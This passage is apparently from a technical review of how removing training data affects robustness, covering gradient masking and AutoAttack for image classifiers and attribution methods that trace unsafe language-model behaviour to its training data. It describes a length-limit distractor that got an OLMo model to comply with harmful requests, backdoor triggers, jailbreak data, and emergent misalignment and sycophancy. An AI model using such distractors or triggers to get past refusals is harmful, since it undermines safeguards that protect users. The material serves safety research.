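PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. If filtering the training data makes PGD miss more of them, the retrained network will seem more robust even if it is as easy to fool as before. This often happens because the gradients no longer point the attack in a useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking.

High confidence can leave PGD without a usable gradient. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the last layer's output for the correct class is 2 higher than for the other, 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying all outputs by 10 increases the gap to 20 and reduces 1 − p to about 0.000000002, without changing any predicted class. If the gap is large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

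Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 model until they divided the model's outputs by a constant, which can't change its predictions. PGD could also fail after filtering, since a network trained without hard images may become more confident.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such failures. It combines four attacks, and a network has to withstand all of them on an image for the image to count as correct:

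- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** starts with large steps and halves the step size when too few of them raise the loss.
- **Auto-PGD with a scale-free loss** aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

In its simplest form, the scale-free loss is

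−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the output for the correct class, z_other is the highest output for any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest outputs overall. For a correctly classified image with outputs of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the outputs by 10 leaves it at −0.5, so high confidence alone can't hide the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020), so a researcher can compare a filtered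 network with others on robustness to both attacks and corruptions.

Gradient masking can also differ between training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that networks trained with identical settings but from different random starts sometimes had much higher accuracy under 10-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Square Attack fooled the networks with this gap more often than PGD did, even though only PGD has access to the gradients. Researchers could mistake such a run for the effect of a filter, so they need to test every run with the stronger attacks.

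Other checks can help detect gradient masking. Gonçalves and colleagues, for example, tested their activation-based defence with PGD attacks of 1 to 200 steps and checked that attacks with access to the gradients were stronger than those without. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that passes the usual five-point check even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from gradient masking.

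An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Later papers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke 13 defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

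If the filter only deletes training images, the retrained network is an ordinary one, with no extra component for an attacker to work around. AutoAttack and longer PGD runs should therefore find most of the weaknesses that an adaptive attack would. Adaptive attacks matter more if the network also uses its activation scores to reject suspicious inputs, or if an attacker can study the filter before poisoning the data.

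### Cheaper substitutes

The full protocol requires adversarially training 260 networks, with five runs of each of two architectures on 26 training sets. These sets are the complete dataset and 25 reduced versions, made by applying five kinds of removal (random, matched, highest loss, low tail and high tail) at five fractions. Choosing one fraction in advance on the held-out images reduces the number of networks to 60, plus the trial runs, which is still a lot of adversarial training.

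Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a sample without any retraining. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss (the Hessian), removing sample x changes the loss on a set of validation samples v by approximately

Σ ∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where ∇L is the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to the weights and the sum runs over the validation samples. A negative value means that removal should help. For a network with a single weight, if H = 100, the sample's gradient is 5 and the validation gradients add up to −2, the estimated change is −2 × 5/100 = −0.1.

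Even Durgule's small network has about 50,000 weights, so H has 2.5 billion entries, and practical methods only approximate its inverse. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of deep networks. It estimates the effect of removing one sample, and adding up 2,500 estimates ignores how the samples interact, for instance when the network can learn the same shortcut from many of them.

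In language models, the estimates also depend on which layers researchers use. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) deliberately added errors to the training data, removed the 30% of samples that scored worst and retrained ten times per setting. Scores from the middle layers identified harmful samples better than scores from the first layers, which earlier work had recommended.

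Three methods reduce the computation in other ways. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the influence formula with a search for unusual gradients. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) computes scores for part of the data and estimates the rest. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repairs the trained network instead of training a new one. A dash in the table means the experiment didn't include that comparison.

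| Method | Data and measure | All data | Random removal | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier gradients, best version | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels, clean accuracy | 82.27% | – | 84.20% |
| Outlier gradients, best version | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong labels, clean accuracy | 57.36% | – | 61.40% |
| Score extrapolation | CIFAR-10, 25% removed, robust accuracy | – | 47.95% | 50.39% |
| Score extrapolation | 2 million synthetic images, 50% removed, robust accuracy (ℓ∞) | – | 63.13% | 63.56% |
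| Unlearning with neuron pruning | CIFAR-10, noise in half the images, clean accuracy | 69.44% | – | 80.20% |

No row includes both a network retrained after random removal and a network trained on all the data. The first is needed to tell how much the choice of samples mattered, and the second to tell whether removing them made the network more robust or just did less damage than random removal.

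#### Outlier gradients

Chhabra and colleagues compute each sample's gradient, usually for the last layer only, and flag 5% of the samples as outliers. To choose them, they use either the size of the gradient, measured with one of two norms, or an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds points that are easy to separate from the rest. They then remove the flagged samples and retrain, so the method saves time on scoring but not on retraining. On CIFAR-10, scoring took between half a second and about two seconds, compared with at least 23 seconds for one standard influence method.

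The score depends partly on activations. For the last layer's weights, the norm of a sample's gradient is ‖p(x) − y‖ · ‖a(x)‖, the prediction error multiplied by the norm of the activations entering that layer, so two samples with the same error can rank differently if one has larger activations. The paper's closest test of whether the activations contribute anything is a comparison with a method that ranks samples only by the predicted probability of their given label. The best gradient version beat that method by less than one point on both datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses exactly this last-layer norm did worse than the simpler method, so the activations may add little.

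The results on images are averages of five runs, with standard deviations between 0.07 and 0.54 points for the three versions. A second, smaller network also improved, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100. The gain over training on all the data is probably real, since random removal did not help when Li, Fan and colleagues tested it on wrong labels. The lead over other methods is less certain. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the best version led when the researchers removed 5% of the data, but a different influence method was slightly ahead at 2.5% and another at 12.5%.

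A small experiment with artificial data shows why measuring how well a method finds bad samples can't replace retraining the network. The researchers gave 20 of 250 points the wrong label. The two norm-based versions correctly identified whether a point was mislabelled 98% of the time, but accuracy after removal and retraining fell from 90% to 87%. The isolation forest was right only 96% of the time, yet accuracy rose to 96%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 test points, but they show that a more accurate detector doesn't necessarily produce a better network.

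#### Score extrapolation

Schmidt and colleagues train a network on a random part of the data, typically 10 to 25%, and score only those images. The score in the table is Dynamic Uncertainty, the probability-based score that Vysogorets and colleagues tested. For every other image, the simpler of their two methods finds the k scored images with the most similar activations and averages their scores:

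S(x) = Σ exp(−Dᵢ) Sᵢ / Σ exp(−Dᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i and Sᵢ is its score. With two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 and scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.25. The activations determine which images count as similar, but their level isn't the score.

When Schmidt and colleagues removed 25% of CIFAR-10, using estimated scores instead of the real ones lost some of the benefit and gave 52.26% robust accuracy. On the two million synthetic images, removal by estimated score did better than random removal by 0.4 points under one kind of attack limit and 0.5 under another. Both gains are smaller than one standard error for independent networks tested on 10,000 images, and the researchers don't report how much the gains varied across runs. They did not compute the real scores at this scale because it would have taken too much computation.

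The method is least accurate for examples with extreme scores, which matter most for testing the hypothesis. A weighted average can't be more extreme than the scores that go into it, so the method tends to underestimate the highest scores and overestimate the lowest. On ImageNet, the images with the largest errors were often atypical, with unusual backgrounds, several objects or poor quality.

#### Unlearning with neuron pruning

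Jin and colleagues' method of scoring images comes closest to the hypothesis. For each unit in one layer, they multiply the activation by the gradient of the network's output, and they use these products to sort the images into a clean group and a noisy group. They then fit a linear formula that predicts an image's group from its activations. They switch off the 15% of units with the most weight in that formula and train the resulting network for 30 more passes on the clean group.

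Switching off the units lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and the extra training raised it to 80.20%. A network retrained from scratch on the clean group reached 72.99%. The repaired network had already trained for 60 passes on all the images, so it kept what it had learned from the noisy ones, useful or not. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that unlearning removes the influence of bad images better than retraining does.

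The choice of units seems to have mattered little, because four simpler ways of choosing them ended between 78.5% and 79.9%. The experiment lacks a control network that gets the extra training with no units switched off. The sorting is also doubtful, because at five of the eight noise levels, retraining from scratch on the supposedly clean images gave lower accuracy than training on everything. The difference was 0.01 points at one level and almost 10 points at another.

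The paper reports no variation between runs and no accuracy under attack. Its abstract describes the noise as wrong labels, but the experiments section places it in the images. Even if these problems were fixed, unlearning could only show whether a trained network can recover from the flagged images. Testing whether those images made the network fragile in the first place requires training a new network without them, because continued training can leave a shortcut in place after the images it was learned from are removed.

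## Can activations find the data behind unsafe language model behaviour?

Researchers have also scored language model training data, removed some of it and retrained. Their scores usually measure how far a sample's activations point along a direction associated with one behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, rather than the overall activation level.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Averaging these lists over a response gives one vector, a. To find a direction for a behaviour, researchers average the vectors of responses that show it and subtract the average of those that don't. The result, v, is a simple probe, which is a classifier or direction used to detect a property from a model's activations. The score of any other response is its projection v · a, or its cosine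 similarity to v, which ignores the lengths of both vectors.

Suppose v = (0, 1). A response with activations (10, 1) has a norm of about 10 but a cosine similarity with v of 0.10. A response with activations (0.5, 2) has a norm of about 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.97. A level score would rank the first response far above the second, while cosine similarity would rank the second far above the first.

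A direction only helps if the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for. It also matters how the researcher tests the retrained model. To test robustness to changed prompts, the researcher compares responses to the same request with and without a change in wording. Most of the studies below instead test average behaviour, by asking a fixed set of questions and counting the bad answers.

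### Harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides the clearest test of robustness. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. The study used OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. After its initial training on text, the model learned to imitate example responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

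Xiao and Aranguri asked both versions of the model to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, and both refused. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT version still refused, but the DPO version complied 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri call such an added instruction a distractor. They saw the same change across 120 prompts of this type from a public collection of chats, and a stronger one in the 32B version of the model.

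Nobody had planted this weakness. Xiao and Aranguri point out that existing benchmarks for data attribution (estimating which training samples caused a behaviour), such as DATE-LM from 2025, rely instead on deliberately poisoned data.

They traced the behaviour to the DPO data as follows:

1. Another language model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three distractors to each. They kept the 150 prompts that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model and only with the distractor.
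2. For each of these prompts, they ran the DPO model's response and the SFT model's response through the SFT model. They subtracted the second average activation vector from the first. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe v.
3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's average activations from the accepted response's. Call this difference d.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of v and d.
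5. They removed the highest-ranking pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT version.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because DPO moves the model away from the rejected response and towards the accepted one, so d indicates roughly what the pair teaches. If both responses contain the same crude language, its effect on d mostly cancels out. But cosine similarity ignores the length of d, so a pair of nearly identical responses can rank as high as a harmful answer paired with a refusal.

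Before retraining, Xiao and Aranguri added v to the SFT model's activations while it was writing. This made the model comply with harmful requests that had a distractor, but hardly affected its answers to the same requests without one. The direction therefore seems to capture the specific weakness, not just harmfulness in general.

In the five highest-ranking pairs, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.59, the accepted response complied with a crude, explicit or insulting request and the rejected response declined. In the five lowest-ranking pairs, with similarities of −0.57 to −0.63, the accepted response declined and the rejected one complied. The prompts at both ends of the ranking are similar, so a filter that removed both ends would delete examples that teach refusal as well as examples that teach compliance.

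| Change to the DPO data | Harmful responses, compared with training on all pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranking pairs | 63% fewer |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels of those pairs | 78% fewer |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% fewer |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, did not noticeably affect the model's mathematics or instruction following. The main text reports no harm on a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but according to the appendix, both filtering and swapping labels slightly increased over-refusal. Swapping labels also made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

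Swapping removes training to comply and adds training to refuse, so its larger effect doesn't mean that those pairs did more harm than the filtering result suggests. Many of the original labels do look wrong, though. GPT-4o had graded several responses to each prompt, and the highest-graded one became the accepted response, even when it complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

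Removing whole sources is much less targeted. If the 20 models appeared equally often and two different models wrote each pair, dropping four of them would delete about 37% of the pairs. DPO created the weakness, so part of the 84% reduction may come from having far less preference data. The fair comparison is with a model trained after dropping four sources at random. The best choice of sources came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences and takes the highest similarity, instead of comparing the pair with their average.

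Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe's ranking with random removal and two other methods. In one, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and the score was the difference between the ratings. The other compared each pair's gradient with the gradients of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour. Filtering with the probe or either of these two methods reduced the behaviour. The probe worked best of the three when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when they removed 3,000, the smallest number tested.

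Ranking all the pairs with the probe also cost less, at about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini. But these figures leave out the cost of building the probe. Step 1 required 3.2 million responses (100 per request from each of two models, with and without distractors), and GPT-5-mini scored all of them. Ranking the training pairs with GPT-5-mini took only 756,000 scores. The cost of finding the 150 prompts also applies to the gradient method, which used the same ones.

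The test prompts came from real chats rather than from Grok 4, which makes it less likely that the probe only fits its own examples, but all 120 have the same format. To check other wordings, Xiao and Aranguri added two randomly chosen distractors from a more varied pool. They found similar trends, but used only ten prompts. There is good evidence of robustness to this one kind of change, but little evidence for other kinds.

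Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without choosing one in advance, by comparing random test prompts with random training pairs and clustering the similarities. One resulting group consisted of harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. They don't claim that this approach would have led them to the distractor problem.

### Concept Influence

The second main test of directions is about a model's general character. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of finding the samples that increase a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the table, L is the training loss on sample x, H is the Hessian, and φ is the loss on test responses that show the trait. For those test responses, f = v · a measures the activation along v. The activations for the training response and for the model's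 own response to the same prompt are a(y) and a(y′). The formulas leave out signs.

| Score | Formula | Time for 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x) | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · (a(y) − a(y′)) | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · a(y) | 57 seconds |

An ordinary influence function estimates which training samples made particular test responses more likely, so it can select samples that merely share the responses' vocabulary or topic. Concept Influence estimates which samples increased the activation along v. In one example, the test response recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary method linked it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to text about oppression, crime and conspiracy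 theories.

Kowal and colleagues derive the two low-compute scores by simplifying Concept Influence. They replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores how the weights interact. They also substitute the identity for the matrix that describes how learning from one text changes the activations on another. This leaves only the alignment between v and the change in activations that would make the training response more likely. They approximate that change with the difference a(y) − a(y′). These simplifications are drastic, so only retraining can show whether the scores still work.

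The vector filter goes further by leaving out the model's own response. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the training response has activations (5, 10) and the model's own response has (5, 9). The vector filter gives the sample a high score of 11, but the projection difference is only 0.8 because the model already responds in much the same way. The vector filter is also the closest of the four to a level score, since doubling all the activations doubles the filter's score.

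The experiments used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half the samples in each were sound, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. A language model then rated the trained models' answers for each trait. The questions differed from the training data, but none appeared in both an original and an altered form, so the test measured average behaviour.

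Removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining greatly reduced the traits. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% made models much more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, models trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and those trained on only the selected part scored roughly ten times as high.

That result is less surprising than it seems, because only half of each full dataset was bad. A good ranking fills the top 10 to 20% with bad samples, which nearly doubles their share. A comparison with a random selection from the bad half would show how much of the increase comes from that larger share.

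Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, avoided the problem by starting with only bad data. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, cars or education, and scored the examples using gradients, not activations. They trained 12 models for each filtered set, with different starting weights and data orders, and asked each model 44 questions.

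After training on all the career advice, about 45% of the answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed this share. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Some bad samples therefore do more harm than others, and the mix of good and bad data can't explain the difference.

Training on a selected 5% of the data gave up to 60% misaligned answers, compared with 20% for a different selection. But training on a random 5% was also slightly worse than training on the full dataset. A small subset can therefore do more harm than the full dataset even when chosen at random, so Kowal and colleagues' result also needs a random-subset control.

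As in Chhabra and colleagues' small experiment, more accurate detection did not lead to better filtering. In a mix of good and bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The influence scores reached only 0.917, yet filtering by them changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. The influence scores worked best for the model that produced them.

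### When the harmful sample doesn't look harmful

The direction scores, which need little compute, work best when the training data resembles the behaviour. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, they did well at tracing the evil trait to extreme opinions and bad medical advice, but much worse with incorrect mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Training on a wrong sum can make a model generally worse, but nothing in the sum's text is evil, so its activations are unlikely to point along an "evil" direction. Gradient scores were more reliable here because they estimate how training on the sample changes the weights.

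The scores that take little compute did better on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This too is a test of average behaviour, and some of the difference in evil scores could come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

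Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues' method, has no consistent advantage. It did better than ordinary influence functions in the emergent misalignment tests, but a score that takes less compute beat it in some of those tests and in the test on OpenAssistant.

A sample with clearly harmful content can be hard to find if most of its words are harmless. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token response have a projection of 10 along v and the other 95 have a projection of 0. The average is 0.5, so an ordinary response with a small positive projection on every token can score higher. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* addresses this problem by reducing the noise from neutral tokens when it compares the activations or gradients of training samples with those of a few known unsafe examples. The noise is reduced in both the training samples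 and the unsafe examples. This improved attribution considerably for detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and gender bias, and it did better than earlier methods, most of which use classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text.

An earlier version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), used only gradients. For the jailbreak test, the team mixed 97 or 65 unsafe samples into about 41,600 benign conversations. The unsafe samples made up roughly 0.2% of the data, although the paper gives a figure below 0.025%. For the target, the team used unsafe training samples that a classifier had flagged and people had checked, because whole model responses gave too noisy a signal.

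Removing the flagged samples and retraining made the models safer. The test sets had only 30 and 20 prompts, so a single response changes the attack success rate by 3 or 5 points. The tests measure average behaviour on unsafe prompts and don't measure how a response changes when someone rewords the request.

Activation similarity can also wrongly select harmless samples that contain a backdoor trigger. In an experiment from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the trigger caused the bad behaviour only when the prompt also met a second condition. Some harmless training samples contained the trigger but did not meet the condition. Ranking by activation similarity selected 21% of these samples, about twice as many as random selection, probably because similarity reflects everything two texts have in common, including the trigger.

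A gradient method that targeted the specific wrong answer selected almost none of the harmless trigger samples. Removing the 10% of samples it ranked highest cut attack success from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy. This tests robustness to a changed prompt, because the behaviour depends on the trigger, but the successful filter used gradients, not activations.

### Predicting the effects before training

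Xiao and Aranguri could look for the cause of a behaviour only after DPO had produced it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such behaviours from the data alone, an approach Goodfire calls predictive data debugging.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as bold text or refusals. Bhalla and colleagues ran the responses in Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs, through the SFT version of a model. They grouped features that tend to occur together and grouped pairs whose responses contain similar features, regardless of which response was accepted. For each feature group m and pair i, they computed

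u(i, m) = share of features present in the accepted response − share present in the rejected one.

They then compared the average of u inside each group of pairs with its average over the rest of the data. If refusal features average −0.30 among harmful requests framed as fiction and +0.02 elsewhere, the difference of −0.32 predicts that training will weaken refusals for such requests.

After training Llama 3.1 8B on the data, Bhalla and colleagues compared the predictions with the changes in the model's responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). A version that predicts changes for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. The comparison tests average behaviour on prompts from the training data. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measured changes, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour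 that people would notice.

In a separate retraining experiment on safety, Bhalla and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on benign prompts from those on harmful ones. They scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction at any single token, so that neutral tokens would not dilute the score. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest relative to the accepted one.

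They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

Here Δ measures how much more the model has come to favour the accepted response since the start of DPO, β is a constant, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the accepted and rejected responses. With λ = −2, a pair whose accepted response scores one unit lower on refusal than its rejected response starts with a pull of 0.12 on the weights, instead of the usual 0.50. If the accepted response scores one unit higher, the pair starts with a pull of 0.88.

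| Model | Harmful responses before DPO | Harmful, all pairs | Harmful, 5% removed | Harmful, reward shaping | Harmless requests answered, all pairs | Harmless, 5% removed | Harmless, reward shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
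| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

The 70B model used a different preference dataset, so the filter worked on more than one dataset. The filter cut harmful responses by 28% to 75% and changed general accuracy by no more than one point. But all four models also answered fewer harmless requests, so some of the gain probably comes from refusing more often in general. With reward shaping, this side effect was much larger in three of the models.

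These results have no control in which randomly chosen data was removed. The table shows the best of three filter sizes for the two smaller models, but the larger models were tested with only one size. Some of the safety tests use plain harmful requests and others use jailbreaks, so the averages partly measure robustness to changed prompts, though none of the attacks was adaptive.

Removing data was less successful for behaviours that occur only with particular prompts. DPO made Llama 3.1 8B praise users who asked confused questions about physics, invent web links on sensitive topics and write an odd type of fan fiction. The best intervention for each reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Even after the researchers removed the matching fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The researchers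 suspect that related samples had the same effect.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It announced in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it was building the techniques into its platform, Silico. Ai2's favourable account of the work (2026) describes Goodfire's experiments but doesn't replicate them. The research groups also overlap, since Aranguri and Kowal are both authors of *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and Paulo and Jaburi worked on both *Concept Influence* and the bad-advice study. Ai2's data and models are public, so other researchers can check the findings. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that filtering often had very little effect on the behaviours they tried to remove from OLMo.

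## Why does filtering language model data often fail?

In Rosser and Lee's experiments, filtering generally did no better than removing random samples for any behaviour except refusal, although they had expected it to work. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear in OLMo 3 7B during supervised fine-tuning, scored the training samples for each one, removed the highest-scoring samples and retrained.

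### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Repeating the full fine-tuning for every filter would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee ran a smaller version. They started each run from the same checkpoint, saved just before fine-tuning, and used about 25,000 samples, or 1% of the original data, with the same mix of categories. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

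The behaviours were using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and another language model graded the answers. They ranked the training samples in four ways:

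- **Probe.** A larger OLMo model wrote strong examples and counterexamples of the behaviour, and a simple classifier found the direction w that best separates their activations. The score is ŵ · (h(x) − μ), where h(x) is the sample's average activation vector, μ is the average over all samples, and ŵ is w scaled to length 1.
- **Activation shift.** The score is v̂ · (h₁(x) − h₀(x)), where h₀ and h₁ are the sample's average activations before and after fine-tuning. The direction v̂ is the average shift on questions that bring out the behaviour, again scaled to length 1.
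- **LLM judge.** Gemini 3 Flash read each sample and rated from −5 to 5 how much it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.
- **EKFAC.** This is an approximate influence function, which uses gradients.

Both activation scores measure a direction, not the overall level.

Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of samples, then the highest-scoring 25%, and compared each result with random removal of the same number. Filtering failed most clearly on the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the samples, or 50 out of 25,000, combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 highest-scoring samples did not reduce how often the model produced the phrase.

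The probe for ethical frameworks seemed to succeed, but the model trained on its filtered data had barely learned to act as an assistant, and on the other behaviours it scored like the checkpoint before fine-tuning. The whole setup is prone to this problem. The small version gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so a filter can appear to remove a behaviour just by making the model worse at answering. Removing samples at random can also appear to work. As Rosser and Lee removed more samples to reduce both-sides answers, the behaviour declined equally fast whether the LLM judge chose the samples or they were chosen at random.

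They also tried editing the data by deleting the asterisks that mark bold text, but this did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. A commenter's quick replication suggested that removing bold from the right documents does help. In that replication, the checkpoint already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so the result may depend on the questions or the prompt format.

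Another commenter called the title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mildly misleading, and an author agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. The title is also broad for a study of seven hand-picked behaviours in a scaled-down version of one model's fine-tuning.

### A case where the same scores worked

To check their scores, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on only the harmless conversations did not. They then used each method to remove 6,000 samples and retrained.

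| Removal by | Risky samples left | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 of 6,000 | 0% |

Filtering by activation shift left more risky samples in the data than filtering by EKFAC, but halved the rate of misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the difference in rates is about four standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The activation score probably removed the more influential samples, which would fit the bad-advice study's finding that some bad samples do much more harm than others.

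But this test is far easier than the main one, because half the data was bad, the bad data came from a single source, and the researchers removed half of the dataset. A score that works here might still miss 50 important samples among 25,000.

### Behaviours that coding problems bring out

In their most informative experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the checkpoint on coding problems only, and separately on reasoning and science problems only, without scoring any data. The broad behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

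If training on coding problems is enough to make a model present both sides of a political question, deleting the political samples can't prevent it. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these behaviours were already in the checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens, focused on mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. Some of that text closely resembles the fine-tuning data. On this view, almost any fine-tuning on chat data makes the model act as an assistant more consistently, and the behaviours appear as part of that role.

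Two further checks support this. In the first, starting the checkpoint's reasoning with the word "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviours but made no difference for refusal. In the second, the researchers cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and let the checkpoint continue it. The checkpoint showed most of the behaviours by itself, but refusing and validating feelings seemed to be learned during fine-tuning.

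Refusal was also the behaviour that filtering could reduce. When Rosser and Lee took the quarter of samples ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only data, refusal came back. The LLM judge and the probe worked best for refusal, and the probe took much less compute.

This explanation fits validating feelings less well, because fine-tuning seemed to teach that behaviour and filtering still failed. Rosser and Lee repeated the test from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better this time, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. So mid-training may explain part of the failure, but they tried only two behaviours and had to train for four times as long to get a coherent assistant.

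### Seven hypotheses from Google DeepMind

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind had similar trouble filtering fine-tuning data for Gemini. They listed seven possible explanations and tested them on three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning:

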